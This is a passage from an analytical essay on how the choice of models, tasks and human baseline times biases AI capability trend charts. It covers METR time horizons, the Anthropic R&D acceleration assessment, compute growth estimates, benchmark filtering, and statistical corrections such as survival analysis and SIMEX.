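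That last reason is sound for a chart of records but not for a chart of typical systems. About half of the models on the old suite were record setters, compared with 11 of the 14 on the new one. The three reasons also don't obviously explain every omission. Grok 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had both set records on the old suite, yet neither was among the 14. METR added GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in early February.

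Losing the oldest models can change the slope substantially. On the original tasks, METR's doubling time was 196 days for the whole series, 165 days for models since 2023 and 109 days for models since 2024. Progress may have sped up, but an analyst with only the recent models would report a shorter doubling time without knowing that it was unusual. METR kept the three GPT models in the series by carrying over their old estimates, although its new tasks also affected the trend.

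Anyone can run an open-weights model years after its release, but a closed model becomes unavailable when its developer retires it. Someone who reconstructs the 2023 frontier from models that are still available will therefore include too many open-weights models. If those were behind the best closed models at the time, the reconstructed frontier starts too low and the trend looks too steep. The easiest precaution is to test models before they are retired. METR used its older software to run o1-preview and an early version of GPT-4 on the new tasks before those models were withdrawn.

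### New systems that never enter

METR can't test every new model, since one evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks. It prioritizes evaluations that help it assess the risks of AI systems acting on their own, and sometimes tests a model out of curiosity. This sample probably leans towards strong models, which distorts a frontier chart very little as long as METR doesn't skip a model that would set a record.

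Unreleased models are a harder problem. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's most recent overview of its capability tests, covers only public models. The public frontier is always behind the internal one, and its slope matches the internal slope only if the delay stays the same. Suppose developers hold models back for two months at the start of a year and for six months at the end. The public frontier then advances by eight months' worth of progress in twelve months, so its slope is a third too low. If developers shorten the delay instead, the public slope is too high.

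### The Anthropic assessment of November 2026

Outsiders rarely see how adding unreleased models changes a chart. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an exception. METR staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing employees to find out whether Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, was progressing faster than before. The published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index.

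According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other methods of analysis gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio was 1.4.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone were compatible with a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, the first of a new and more capable model family, and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. He thinks the internal models rule that out. Including them also raised the estimate to 1.9, from the roughly 1.7 that Anthropic had published earlier.

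A jump and a faster trend are easy to confuse in a short series. Anthropic had earlier fitted a line of about 13.6 points a year through its record-setting models up to Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that line, or about five months of progress at the old rate. In a one-year window, a jump of that size would make total growth 1.4 times what the old rate would produce, even with no lasting change in the rate. Claude Opus 4.7, released later, was only 1 point above the old line. Anthropic left it out when calculating the change in slope because it set no record. In an analysis of every release, it would have been evidence that the old trend was continuing.

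dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a page of short posts on the forum LessWrong, had Claude redraw METR's chart with different models and trend lines. One version left out Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-sized family, and allowed a jump at Mythos. The slope after the jump was then 1.63 times the earlier one. Starting the faster trend ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview gave 1.69. Leaving out the Mythos models as well produced a recent slope of 34.8 points a year, steeper than the 27 to 29 of the Mythos line. It seems odd that removing the strongest models should make progress look faster, but the Opus models started lower and were catching up. As dprkay notes, the two lines would soon cross, so at least one of these slopes can't last.

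| Models and trend line | Recent slope as a multiple of the earlier one |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's public and internal models, one change of slope (METR) | 1.9 |
| Without Sonnet, with a jump at Mythos (dprkay) | 1.63 |
| The same, with the faster trend starting ten weeks later (dprkay) | 1.69 |
| Models from all developers (METR) | 1.4 |

Two of the internal models have the same dates as public ones and differ from them by only 1.6 to 1.7 points. dprkay thinks each pair is the same trained model at different stages. If so, the internal models add data points to the chart but little independent evidence about the trend.

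The gap between 1.9 and 1.4 is more important than the differences among the Anthropic-only lines. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. In a post written after the assessment, nostalgebraist suggests a third explanation (*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, begun in 2024). The industry frontier became about twice as steep in 2024, but the change came from OpenAI, whose models then made up most of the frontier. Anthropic's line shows no break in 2024, but its slope roughly doubled in late 2025. On this reading, each company sped up once, and Anthropic may have been later to gain from large-scale training of reasoning models. That would also explain the lower figure for all developers, because their earlier slope already included OpenAI's gains.

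An industry frontier can bend upwards even when no developer speeds up. Suppose one developer is at 100 and gains 6 points a year, while another is at 90 and gains 14. The second overtakes the first after 15 months, and the frontier then rises by 14 points a year instead of 6. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* describes the same effect in revenue. OpenAI's revenue was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. As Anthropic's share grew, growth of the total rose from 3.2-fold in 2024 to 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annualised rate of 8-fold in 2026.

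The public evidence is not enough to determine what caused Anthropic's acceleration. METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, but Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025, so nostalgebraist's explanation of how the acceleration began could still be right. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the redactions include METR's reasons for crediting AI. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the full version. The chart supports the claim that Anthropic's line became steeper, probably by a factor of 1.6 to 1.9, but not the claim that AI as a whole is now advancing twice as fast.

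### The growth of training compute

A jump near the end of a short series also affected one of the best-known estimates in the field. OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (Amodei and Hernandez, 2018) estimated that the training compute of the largest runs, meaning the amount of calculation used to train a model, had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. It had grown more than 300,000-fold between AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, and AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 Go-playing program. Amodei and Hernandez selected results that were well known, had used a lot of compute for their time and came with enough detail for an estimate.

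Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, used a broader sample of 123 milestone systems going back to the 1950s. They found that compute had doubled about every six months since 2010, and that a separate group of large-scale models had appeared in late 2015, using 10 to 100 times as much compute as other systems of the time.

Growth of 300,000-fold is about 18 doublings. At one doubling every six months, the five years from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero would contain only 10, which leaves 8 to explain. A sample limited to heavy users of compute starts with ordinary systems, because there was no large-scale group in 2012, and ends with large-scale ones. Moving from one group to the other adds between 3.3 and 6.6 doublings, so sample choice could account for roughly 40 to 80% of the 8. AlphaGo Zero used an extreme amount of compute even for a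 large model, which probably explains some of the rest.

The doubling time in the 2018 estimate was so short because the estimate combined a sample of only the largest models with a short window that had a jump near its end. Restricting the sample to the largest models doesn't produce such fast growth by itself. Sevilla and Roldán (2024), writing for Epoch AI, estimated that frontier training compute has grown by a factor of four to five a year since 2010, doubling every five to six months. Extending the 2018 trend for another five years would have predicted about 200 times as much growth as a six-month doubling time.

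### Declaring the rule and checking it

A curator should set the inclusion rule before looking at the scores, and make it precise enough that someone else, given a list of all releases, would pick the same systems. The rule has to say what counts as a separate system, which settings and variants are eligible, and whether unreleased models can enter. The chart should also come with a list of eligible systems that have no result, with the reason for each. The headline should include the rule so that others can test the claim, as in "Anthropic's index score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, counting internal models" rather than "AI progress has doubled."

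The curator can then run these checks:

- Refit the trend with every release, with records only and with main releases only. Epoch AI, for example, found that separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted three of its four capability measures best.
- Remove each model in turn, then each developer. If the slope depends on one developer, the chart is about that developer.
- Fit a one-time jump as an alternative to a change of slope, especially when the newest models are the strongest.
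- Test each new record holder again on fresh runs and plot the second result, which removes the luck that helped it set the record.
- Count the entries and the settings per model in each year, and multiply the change in $c_n$ by the measurement error to see how much of the rise selection could have produced.
- Give the missing systems plausible high and low scores and refit. If the sign or rough size of a claimed acceleration changes, the series is too incomplete to support it.

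## Choosing which tasks enter the series

A trend that includes every AI system can still mislead if its tasks come from a narrow part of the work it is supposed to describe. Benchmark authors rarely draw tasks at random. They want a test that separates current systems and stays useful for a while, so they favour tasks that the best systems fail today but might soon pass. Thomas Kwa, a lead author of the time-horizon paper, says in a post for METR that its team mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but may manage in one or two years. The team tries to make each task equally fair to people and models, but Kwa accepts that choosing tasks this way may still bias the results.

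### Tasks that enter late

This habit leaves out most tasks that AI systems already do reliably, along with tasks that look hopeless or that no program can grade. The invented figures below show what can happen when a benchmark contains only the tasks in between.

| Kind of task | Share of all work | Success at the start | Success two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already solved | 40% | 100% | 100% |
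| Within reach | 30% | 0% | 80% |
| Hopeless or ungradable | 30% | 0% | 5% |
| All work | 100% | 40% | 65.5% |

The benchmark score rises by 80 points while success on all work rises by 25.5, so the benchmark's slope is about three times too steep. Its score is 40 points too low at the start and 14.5 points too high at the end. When the benchmark saturates, its developers will probably look for the next set of tasks within reach, and the steep rise will start again.

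Benchmark authors can also select in the opposite direction. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* notes that some visual puzzle benchmarks were designed to be harder for AI than for humans. Scores on such benchmarks understate general ability and may jump once developers find a method that works on the puzzles.

METR's suite does include some easy tasks, the very short ones needed to measure the oldest models. Kwa says it doesn't matter much whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds. Going from half a second to o3's 110 minutes takes 13.7 doublings, and going from three seconds takes 11.1, so a sixfold difference in GPT-2's horizon only changes the doubling time from 5.4 to 6.7 months.

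The long tasks are a bigger concern. Suppose the long tasks in the suite are unusually clear and easy to check, which triples a model's odds of success compared with typical work of the same length. At METR's average slope of about 0.87 in the time-horizon formula, the measured horizon would then be 3.6 times the horizon on typical work. If early models had no such advantage, task choice would account for 1.8 of the nearly 12 doublings, and the true doubling time would be about 18% longer than the published one.

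There were also few long tasks to choose from. According to *How to game the METR plot*, only 14 tasks in METR's data took between one and four hours, the range that mattered most for the best models of 2025. Passing nine of those tasks instead of seven raises a model's odds of success on them by a factor of 1.8, which would double its estimated horizon if the estimate used only those tasks. The real effect is smaller because the fit uses the whole suite. Still, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. METR calculates these intervals by resampling its own tasks, so they don't include error from leaving out other kinds of task.

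### Filtering against current models

Some benchmark developers accept a question only after checking that current models fail it. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a 2025 benchmark of expert-written academic questions by Phan and colleagues, first tested contributors' questions on several leading models. It rejected an exact-answer question if any model answered correctly, but allowed one correct response to a multiple-choice question because a model might guess. Human experts then reviewed the questions that passed.

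A small example shows how such a filter changes scores. Half of 1,000 questions are impossible, and any given model has a 50% chance of answering each of the others correctly. Models A and B are equally able, and each would score about 25% on the full set. If the filter removes the 250 questions that A gets right, A scores 0% on the remaining 750. B gets half of the 250 remaining answerable questions right, so it scores 125 out of 750, or about 17%.

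A would also score about 17% on a second attempt if its failures were bad luck on one attempt, but it would stay at zero if it lacks the knowledge. In both cases the test makes A look worse than B on the first attempt, although they are equally able.

Filtering with more models makes the remaining set harder still. If each model's successes are independent of the others', the results are as follows.

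| Models used as filters | Questions left | Impossible questions among them | Score of a new, equally able model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 50% | 25% |
| 1 | 750 | 67% | 17% |
| 2 | 625 | 80% | 10% |
| 5 | 516 | 97% | 1.5% |

Real models tend to get the same questions right and wrong, so each additional filter removes fewer questions than this. But a new model that gets the same questions wrong as the filter models will also score lower than B did.

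The filter distorts the slope most when the chart includes the models that did the filtering. If a later model answers 80% of the possible questions, scores on the full set would rise from 25% to 40%, a gain of 15 points. On the set filtered by A, the later model scores 27%, which is a gain of 27 points over A's 0% but only 10 over B's 17%. An analyst should therefore leave the filtering models out of the trend, or test them on questions set aside before filtering.

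Questions with wrong answer keys are especially likely to pass a filter that keeps only questions models fail, because a correct answer is marked wrong. If 50 of 1,000 questions have wrong keys and models get half of the sound ones right, keeping only the questions that five independent models all fail raises the share of wrong keys from 5% to 63%. Expert review after filtering is therefore essential, and if scores level off well below 100%, the questions that models still miss may be faulty.

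### How far results carry across domains

In July 2025, METR tested whether its software results held in other domains by estimating time horizons from nine existing benchmarks. When only a model's overall score was available, METR assumed the average slope from its own suite and found the horizon that would produce that score. This method takes little work, but METR warns that the errors can be large when a model's horizon is far from the benchmark's typical task length.

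Software, competition mathematics and science questions all gave horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more, doubling every two to six months. For visual computer use, in which a model operates a computer through its screen, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. That gap equals 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, or about two years at four months per doubling. One computer-use benchmark's developers traced 75% of failures to inaccurate mouse clicks, so poor tooling may have caused part of the gap. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software doubled much more slowly, about every 20 months.

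These results support fast growth beyond software, although METR says that benchmark authors may favour domains where they expect progress soon. The method also excludes some domains, because METR calculates a horizon only where longer tasks are clearly harder for models. On video questions, the length of the video made little difference to difficulty. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, are mostly missing from the benchmarks.

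The mix of tasks can matter more than a year of progress when the gaps between domains are this large. Suppose a model has a horizon of 100 minutes on software and 2 minutes on computer use, with a slope of 0.87 on both. The combined horizon is about 79 minutes if 90% of the tasks at every length are software, and 14 minutes if the two domains have equal shares. If both horizons double every four months while a curator moves from the first mix to the second over a year, the combined horizon grows by only half a doubling instead of three.

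### The dispute over realistic tasks

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the METR chart can't support meaningful conclusions about how fast AI is improving. Much of the argument concerns the choice of human baseliners, but Witkin also criticizes the tasks. All of them can be scored automatically, and none involves working with or against other agents. Few penalize a single mistake or require careful use of a limited resource, and the environment usually changes only when the model acts. METR had itself listed these differences from real-world work and scored its longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors. No model in the original study succeeded on more than 30% of the messiest half, which Witkin thinks should have been the headline result.

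That is good evidence that METR's horizons overstate what the models could do in ordinary jobs, but weaker evidence about how fast they are improving. Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on messy tasks than the tasks' length would predict, but that performance improved at similar rates on messier and cleaner tasks. Their suite has few very messy tasks, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the same is true of the messiest work.

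Witkin's objection about leaked answers is more relevant to the slope. About a third of the tasks in HCAST, the collection that supplied 97 of METR's 170 tasks, have public solutions. Witkin could confirm 35 of the 46 task families that METR used. Eleven had public solutions, and in another ten the tasks themselves were public. A solution can help only models trained after it was posted, so leaks would tend to favour newer models and steepen the trend.

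METR did not comment before the article came out. In a post that doesn't mention Witkin, Kwa concedes several of the same points. Kwa writes that developers can train models on anything a program can grade, which makes it hard to build gradable tasks that don't overstate real-world performance. Kwa still stands by the long-run slope because the horizons cover several orders of magnitude.

In the comments on the article in Transformer, a reader cited METR's comparison across domains as evidence that the trend holds elsewhere. Witkin answered that the other benchmarks share METR's faults, since annotators guessed many of the task lengths, the tasks are just as artificial, and developers tune their models for all of these benchmarks. Witkin therefore thinks the chart should not change anyone's view of how fast AI is improving.

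Because the nine benchmarks share faults, they are weaker support than nine independent studies would be, but they still provide some information. If the true number of doublings between GPT-2 and o3 were six instead of nearly twelve, the faults would have to inflate o3's horizon about 64-fold relative to GPT-2's. Leaks and training on gradable tasks could plausibly account for a few doublings, but nothing in Witkin's article suggests a 64-fold error. METR has also begun to widen its suite. Its November 2026 update includes tasks that depend on judgement, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models are weaker at these than at coding.

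### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid for, and human judges, rather than an automatic grader, decide whether each result is at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

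The low starting score supports Witkin's view that benchmark results overstated what AI could do in paid work. The rise since then is evidence against the idea that fast progress is limited to tasks a program can grade. Much of that rise depends on one model, though, since Anthropic's table gives about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Freelance projects are also a selected part of paid work, because a client has to be able to describe the job to an outsider and recognise a good result. That is harder for work that depends on years of experience inside an organisation.

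### Work inside OpenAI and Google

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares benchmark horizons with results from inside two AI companies. Using the same models on both sides, Naam puts the benchmark horizon at 80% success at 33 times the horizon for OpenAI's internal work and 41 times that for Google's. Using the best model available on 1 September instead of the matched models raises the ratios to 133 and 177, so the choice of model accounts for a factor of about four. The benchmark horizon in the second comparison is 26.7 hours, which implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

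For the benchmark side of these ratios, Naam uses horizons extrapolated from Epoch Capabilities Index scores rather than measured by METR. Any error in that extrapolation also affects the ratios.

OpenAI's internal figures come from its *Research acceleration* (2026), a report on how coding agents affect its own research. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the success rates for two ranges of task length. Fitting the time-horizon formula to both rates, with each range placed at its geometric midpoint (2.8 and 5.7 hours), gives a rough horizon for each month.

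| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 133 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The implied 80% horizon for October is close to Naam's 12 minutes, so that figure is plausible. But the growth rate depends heavily on the success rate chosen. The 50% horizon doubled in about five months, fairly close to the pace of METR's long-run trend, while the 80% horizon hardly moved. Naam also finds slow growth at 80%. The 80% figures here are extrapolations to tasks far shorter than those in either group, and two points are too few to test whether the curve has the right shape.

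OpenAI's definitions also differ from METR's in ways that could produce a large gap. METR gives every model the same tasks, whereas OpenAI counts delegated tasks that agents finish without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the time bands are estimates of human effort. A task doesn't count if the agent needs one hint from a researcher, even if it saved most of a day's work.

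Some delegated tasks may also be impossible or abandoned. If 15% of tasks fail for these reasons, regardless of length, an agent must succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. That raises the required odds of success on those tasks from 4:1 to 16:1 and, with a slope of 0.87, cuts the 80% horizon to about a fifth of its length. The effect on the 50% horizon is much smaller.

The trend inside OpenAI also has a composition problem. As The Rundown AI notes, the mix of delegated tasks changed between March and October, so researchers may have become better at choosing what to delegate. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. At those rates, if all the tasks were writing serving code and 39% of them were replaced with monitoring, average success would rise by 21 points without any improvement in the agents. That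 is an extreme case, and researchers may also have delegated harder work as the agents improved, which would hide progress.

For Google, Naam relies on the model card for Gemini 4 Argon. Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, though some parts of the work are becoming automated while people remain involved. This is consistent with Naam's view that strong benchmark results have not yet led to autonomous research. The finding can't confirm a ratio of 41, because a model could finish many tasks alone without speeding up a project whose slowest step still needs a person.

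Naam is probably right that benchmark horizons greatly overstate how long a task researchers can hand over with 80% confidence. But the same OpenAI data give a fairly fast trend at 50%, so the comparison doesn't show that capability is growing slowly.

### Reweighting to a stated target

Arguments about realism are hard to settle until someone says which work the chart is meant to represent. "Software engineering" is too vague. "Tasks that engineers at mid-sized companies did in 2026, weighted by hours worked" is specific enough to check. An analyst can then adjust an existing suite in five steps:

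1. Define the target by the people doing the work, the period, and the unit of weight, such as tasks, hours or pay.
2. Draw a random sample of that work, including tasks that nobody would have thought of giving to an AI system.
3. Sort both the sample and the suite into groups by features that affect success, such as domain, length, messiness and whether a program can grade the result.
4. Give each suite task a weight equal to its group's share of the target divided by that group's share of the suite.
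5. Recalculate every system's score with the same weights, then fit the trend again.

The unit used to weight tasks can change the score. Anthropic weights its internal measure of how much research Claude leads by human working time, so one ten-hour task counts as much as ten one-hour tasks. Because AI systems usually do worse on longer tasks, weighting by hours tends to give a lower score than counting tasks. Weighting by pay may matter less, since METR found no significant relationship between the price of freelance coding jobs in one set and whether OpenAI's o1 succeeded at them.

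Suppose a suite has 80 clean tasks and 20 messy ones, while the target work is 30% clean and 70% messy. A system succeeds on 70% of the clean tasks and 20% of the messy ones. Its raw score is 60%, but its reweighted score is 0.3 × 70 + 0.7 × 20 = 35%. Each messy task now counts about nine times as much as a clean one, which makes the result less precise. A standard measure of the loss is the effective sample size:

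$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of task $i$. Each clean task has weight 0.375 and each messy task has weight 3.5, so the 100 tasks carry about as much information as 39 equally weighted ones.

Reweighting assumes that, within each group, the suite's tasks resemble the target's. If the suite's messy tasks are still tidier than real messy work, 35% is too high, and we can't detect the error by changing the weights.

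Reweighting can't correct for a group of tasks that is missing from the suite altogether. Suppose the 35% applies to only 60% of the target, and the other 40% is projects that require working with other people. Success on the whole target could be between 21%, if the system fails all of those projects, and 61%, if it completes them all. If success on the measured part rises from 35% to 65% a year later and the missing part gets no worse, overall success has risen by between 18 and 58 percentage points.

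Kwa notes that all the tasks in METR's original time-horizon suite are self-contained, whereas most human work that takes months requires collaboration. A three-year horizon could mean that an AI system can replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager, or someone who works entirely alone. Kwa says there is no right answer about which it means, because the suite has no tasks with repeated human interaction. To settle this, evaluators would have to build such tasks and run both old and new models on them.

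## Measuring task difficulty by human working time

A time horizon depends on which tasks METR chooses and on the length it assigns to each. To assign a length, METR times skilled professionals as they attempt the task, and calls each timed attempt a human baseline. In the original study, these professionals had about five years of relevant experience on average. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. If nobody succeeded, or nobody tried, a researcher estimates the length, sometimes with an expert's help.

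The geometric mean of $n$ times is the $n$th root of their product, so one very slow attempt affects it less than it affects an ordinary average. In the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, METR researcher David Rein explains that some people take several times as long as others, and METR didn't want the slowest to dominate. Kwa estimates in a post for METR that ordinary averages would make the task times about 25% longer.

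The original suite had human baselines for 148 tasks and researchers' estimates for 21, or about 12% of the total. The share of estimates has since grown to 29% of the 228 tasks in the enlarged suite, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026). For the machine learning tasks from a collection called RE-Bench, METR instead fixes the length at eight hours and sets the passing score at the average that people reached in seven to nine hours.

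### Counting unfinished attempts

A mean of successful attempts is conditional on success. Suppose five people attempt a task. Three finish in 2, 3 and 4 hours, and two stop after 8 hours without finishing. METR's method takes the geometric mean of the three successful times (the cube root of 2 × 3 × 4), which is 2.9 hours, and ignores the two unfinished attempts.

Statisticians call the two unfinished times censored, meaning that we know only that the full duration exceeds 8 hours. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use for patients who are still alive when a study ends, can include such cases. Its simplest model assumes that anyone still working has the same chance of finishing in the next hour, however long they have already worked. The durations then follow an exponential distribution, and the best estimate of their mean is the total time worked divided by the number of successes:

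$$\hat{m} = \frac{2+3+4+8+8}{3} = 8.3 \text{ hours}$$

The median of an exponential distribution is $\hat{m}\ln 2$, which is 5.8 hours here. This model also assumes that everyone would finish eventually and that people who stop are no less likely to succeed than those who continue. Its assumption that the chance of finishing stays constant over time is unrealistic, because hardly anyone completes a three-hour job in the first ten minutes. A lognormal model, in which the logarithms of the times follow a normal distribution, avoids that problem and gives a median of 5.4 hours.

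| Method | Length of the task |
|---|---|
| Geometric mean of the three successes | 2.9 hours |
| Middle value of all five attempts | 4.0 hours |
| Lognormal model, median | 5.4 hours |
| Exponential model, median | 5.8 hours |
| Exponential model, mean | 8.3 hours |

The median time of the five attempts is 4 hours. Calculating it doesn't require a model of how long the two unfinished attempts would have taken, because both would have taken more than 4 hours. Even this cautious method gives a task length nearly 40% longer than METR's method does.

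Kwa accepts that survival analysis would increase the estimated task lengths. METR left out failed human attempts because people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. According to *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, METR was also concerned that people had too little incentive to finish long tasks. These are reasons to treat the failures with caution, but not to ignore all of them. Someone who works steadily for eight hours and stops because the day is over has shown that the task takes them more than eight hours, and a survival model handles that case correctly. The model overstates the length if the person spent much of the time not working, and understates it if the people who gave up were those least likely to finish. Rein would also like to use the failures, but thinks METR would need more attempts per task. The enlarged suite typically has about four.

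Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, raised a more basic problem with counting only people who can do a task. People who can multiply 67 by 34 by hand need a couple of minutes, and people who can solve a simple differential equation may need about as long, so the two tasks would get similar lengths even though far fewer people can do the second. Rein replied that METR wants to separate expertise from length, and that length may track something like the number of actions a task requires. On that view, length is defined as the average time among people who can do the task. But the suite doesn't cleanly separate expertise from length. One of Rein's examples of a hard task, breaking a modified version of an old cryptographic algorithm, depends more on expertise than on a long series of steps. Rein believed METR had only estimated that task's length.

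### Errors in level and errors in slope

Whether a mistake in task lengths distorts the trend depends on how the mistake varies with length. Let $t$ be a task's true length and $t'$ the length METR assigns, and suppose that

$$t' = c\,t^{\gamma}$$

Substituting this into the time-horizon formula gives a measured horizon $h' = c\,h^{\gamma}$ for a true horizon $h$. The constant $c$ multiplies every horizon by the same factor, so it doesn't affect the doubling time. The exponent $\gamma$ multiplies the slope of log horizon over time, so a true doubling time of $T$ is measured as $T/\gamma$.

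The choice of whom to time mostly affects $c$. When Kwa and colleagues used a small set of issues from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix them as the people who maintained the code. The AI agents' success rates matched what the contractors' times predicted. A two-hour horizon in contractors' time would therefore be only 7 to 24 minutes in maintainers' time. At one doubling every 207 days, that gap equals 16 to 28 months of progress. The doubling time would stay the same as long as METR timed the same kind of person on short and long tasks.

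Leaving out failed attempts affects both $c$ and $\gamma$, because people rarely fail the short tasks. They succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts at tasks of up to 30 seconds, but in only about half of their attempts at longer tasks. Counting the failures should therefore increase the time estimates most for the long tasks and make the trend slightly steeper.

In the late November 2026 reanalysis by ErnestScribbler, counting failures lengthened horizons by 28 to 47% but barely changed doubling times. METR's analysis treats each task length as exactly known, whereas the reanalysis carried uncertainty from failed attempts, small numbers of attempts, and estimates for tasks that nobody completed through to the horizons and doubling times. The doubling time is stable because the horizon doubled nearly 12 times between GPT-2 and o3. If the whole increase applied to o3 and none of it to GPT-2, it would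 add about half a doubling, and the doubling time would fall by roughly 3 to 5%.

The reanalysis found greater uncertainty about the level of the horizons. Including the uncertainty in human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. If all the task lengths were off in the same direction by the typical difference between two people's times, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3.

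ErnestScribbler asked METR for data to test whether the times for harder tasks came from more skilled people, the one bias that the reanalysis could not test. This bias can arise even if METR did not assign harder tasks to more skilled people. If everyone tries every task but only the most skilled half can finish the hardest ones, the successful times on those tasks come only from that half.

Suppose the people timed on the longest tasks worked twice as fast as those timed on the shortest, with speed changing steadily in between. METR's tasks span a factor of roughly 10,000 in length, so $\gamma$ would be about 0.925 and the published doubling time of 207 days should have been about 191. The wide range of task lengths is also why Kwa trusts the long-run slope. METR could measure the bias by comparing people's speeds on tasks that several of them completed, and then adjust the times on the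 harder tasks.

The wide range gives less protection when an error affects only the longest tasks. Kwa credits a METR colleague, Tom Cunningham, with noting that most of these tasks have no human baselines, so a systematic error in their estimated lengths could misstate how much progress accelerated in 2025. After METR enlarged the suite in January 2026, only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more had human baselines. If the estimates for long tasks were twice the true lengths, models would appear to gain an extra doubling, unrelated to ability, as they moved from tasks with baselines to tasks with estimates. If that happened over a year with three real doublings, the chart would show four, and the doubling time would appear to be three months instead of four.

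Collecting more human baselines for long tasks is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that two baselines for each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost over a million dollars. METR now needs accurate task lengths in this range, since Kinniment and colleagues put the horizons of the best public models at up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks.

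*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* uses the failed attempts in another way. It defines the horizon as the task length at which an AI system is as reliable as the human baseliners, rather than the length at which the system succeeds half the time. People also fail more often on long tasks, which is an argument against holding AI systems to a fixed success rate. The resulting horizon doubles every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period.

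Much of that difference could come from the falling human success rate. With METR's average slope of about 0.87, lowering the required success rate from 95% to 50% lengthens a model's horizon about 30-fold, or nearly five doublings, without any change in the model. If people gave up on long tasks partly because they had little reason to continue, some of those doublings reflect their low motivation. The 1.9-month figure is therefore weak evidence that AI ability is growing faster than METR's curve shows.

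### Noise in the task lengths

Random errors also matter, although they don't favour any particular length. In a March 2026 note for METR, Alexander Barry estimated their size from tasks that several people had completed. About 80% of single successful attempts fell within a factor of three of the task's true length, which Barry approximated by the geometric mean of the successful times. Averaging four successful times narrows the factor to about 1.6. For researchers' estimates, the factor was four when Barry compared them with baselines that METR obtained later. That comparison covers only tasks that somebody completed, and estimates for the others may be worse.

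Noise in time estimates means that the tasks with the longest estimates tend to be shorter than they look. For example, a suite might have 40 tasks that take 4 hours and 10 that take 16. Each estimate has an 80% chance of being right, a 10% chance of being four times too long and a 10% chance of being four times too short. On average, 4 of the 4-hour tasks and 8 of the 16-hour tasks will have an estimate of 16 hours. A model that completes every 4-hour task and no 16-hour task then succeeds on a third of the tasks estimated at 16 hours. This raises the 50% horizons of the strongest models, which depend on the longest tasks in the suite. Noise also tends to lower 80% horizons, because models fail some long tasks that have short estimates.

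Barry could not remove the noise, so he added more and measured what happened. The method, called SIMEX for "simulate and extrapolate", has three steps:

1. Multiply the task lengths by random factors of about the size of the estimated noise, and refit the horizons. Repeat this 200 times at each of several noise levels.
2. Fit a curve that relates the average horizon to the amount of added noise.
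3. Extend the curve backwards past zero added noise, to the point where the original noise would also be gone.

This correction reduced the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, then the model with the longest measured horizon, by 36%, from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. The horizons of models before Claude Opus 4.5 changed little. The correction is very uncertain because it extends a curve into a region with no data. Adding noise equal to the original amount sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it, and Barry could not rule out a true reduction anywhere from 0 to 60%. Capping all tasks at eight hours, a cruder correction, reduced recent horizons by 10 to 15%.

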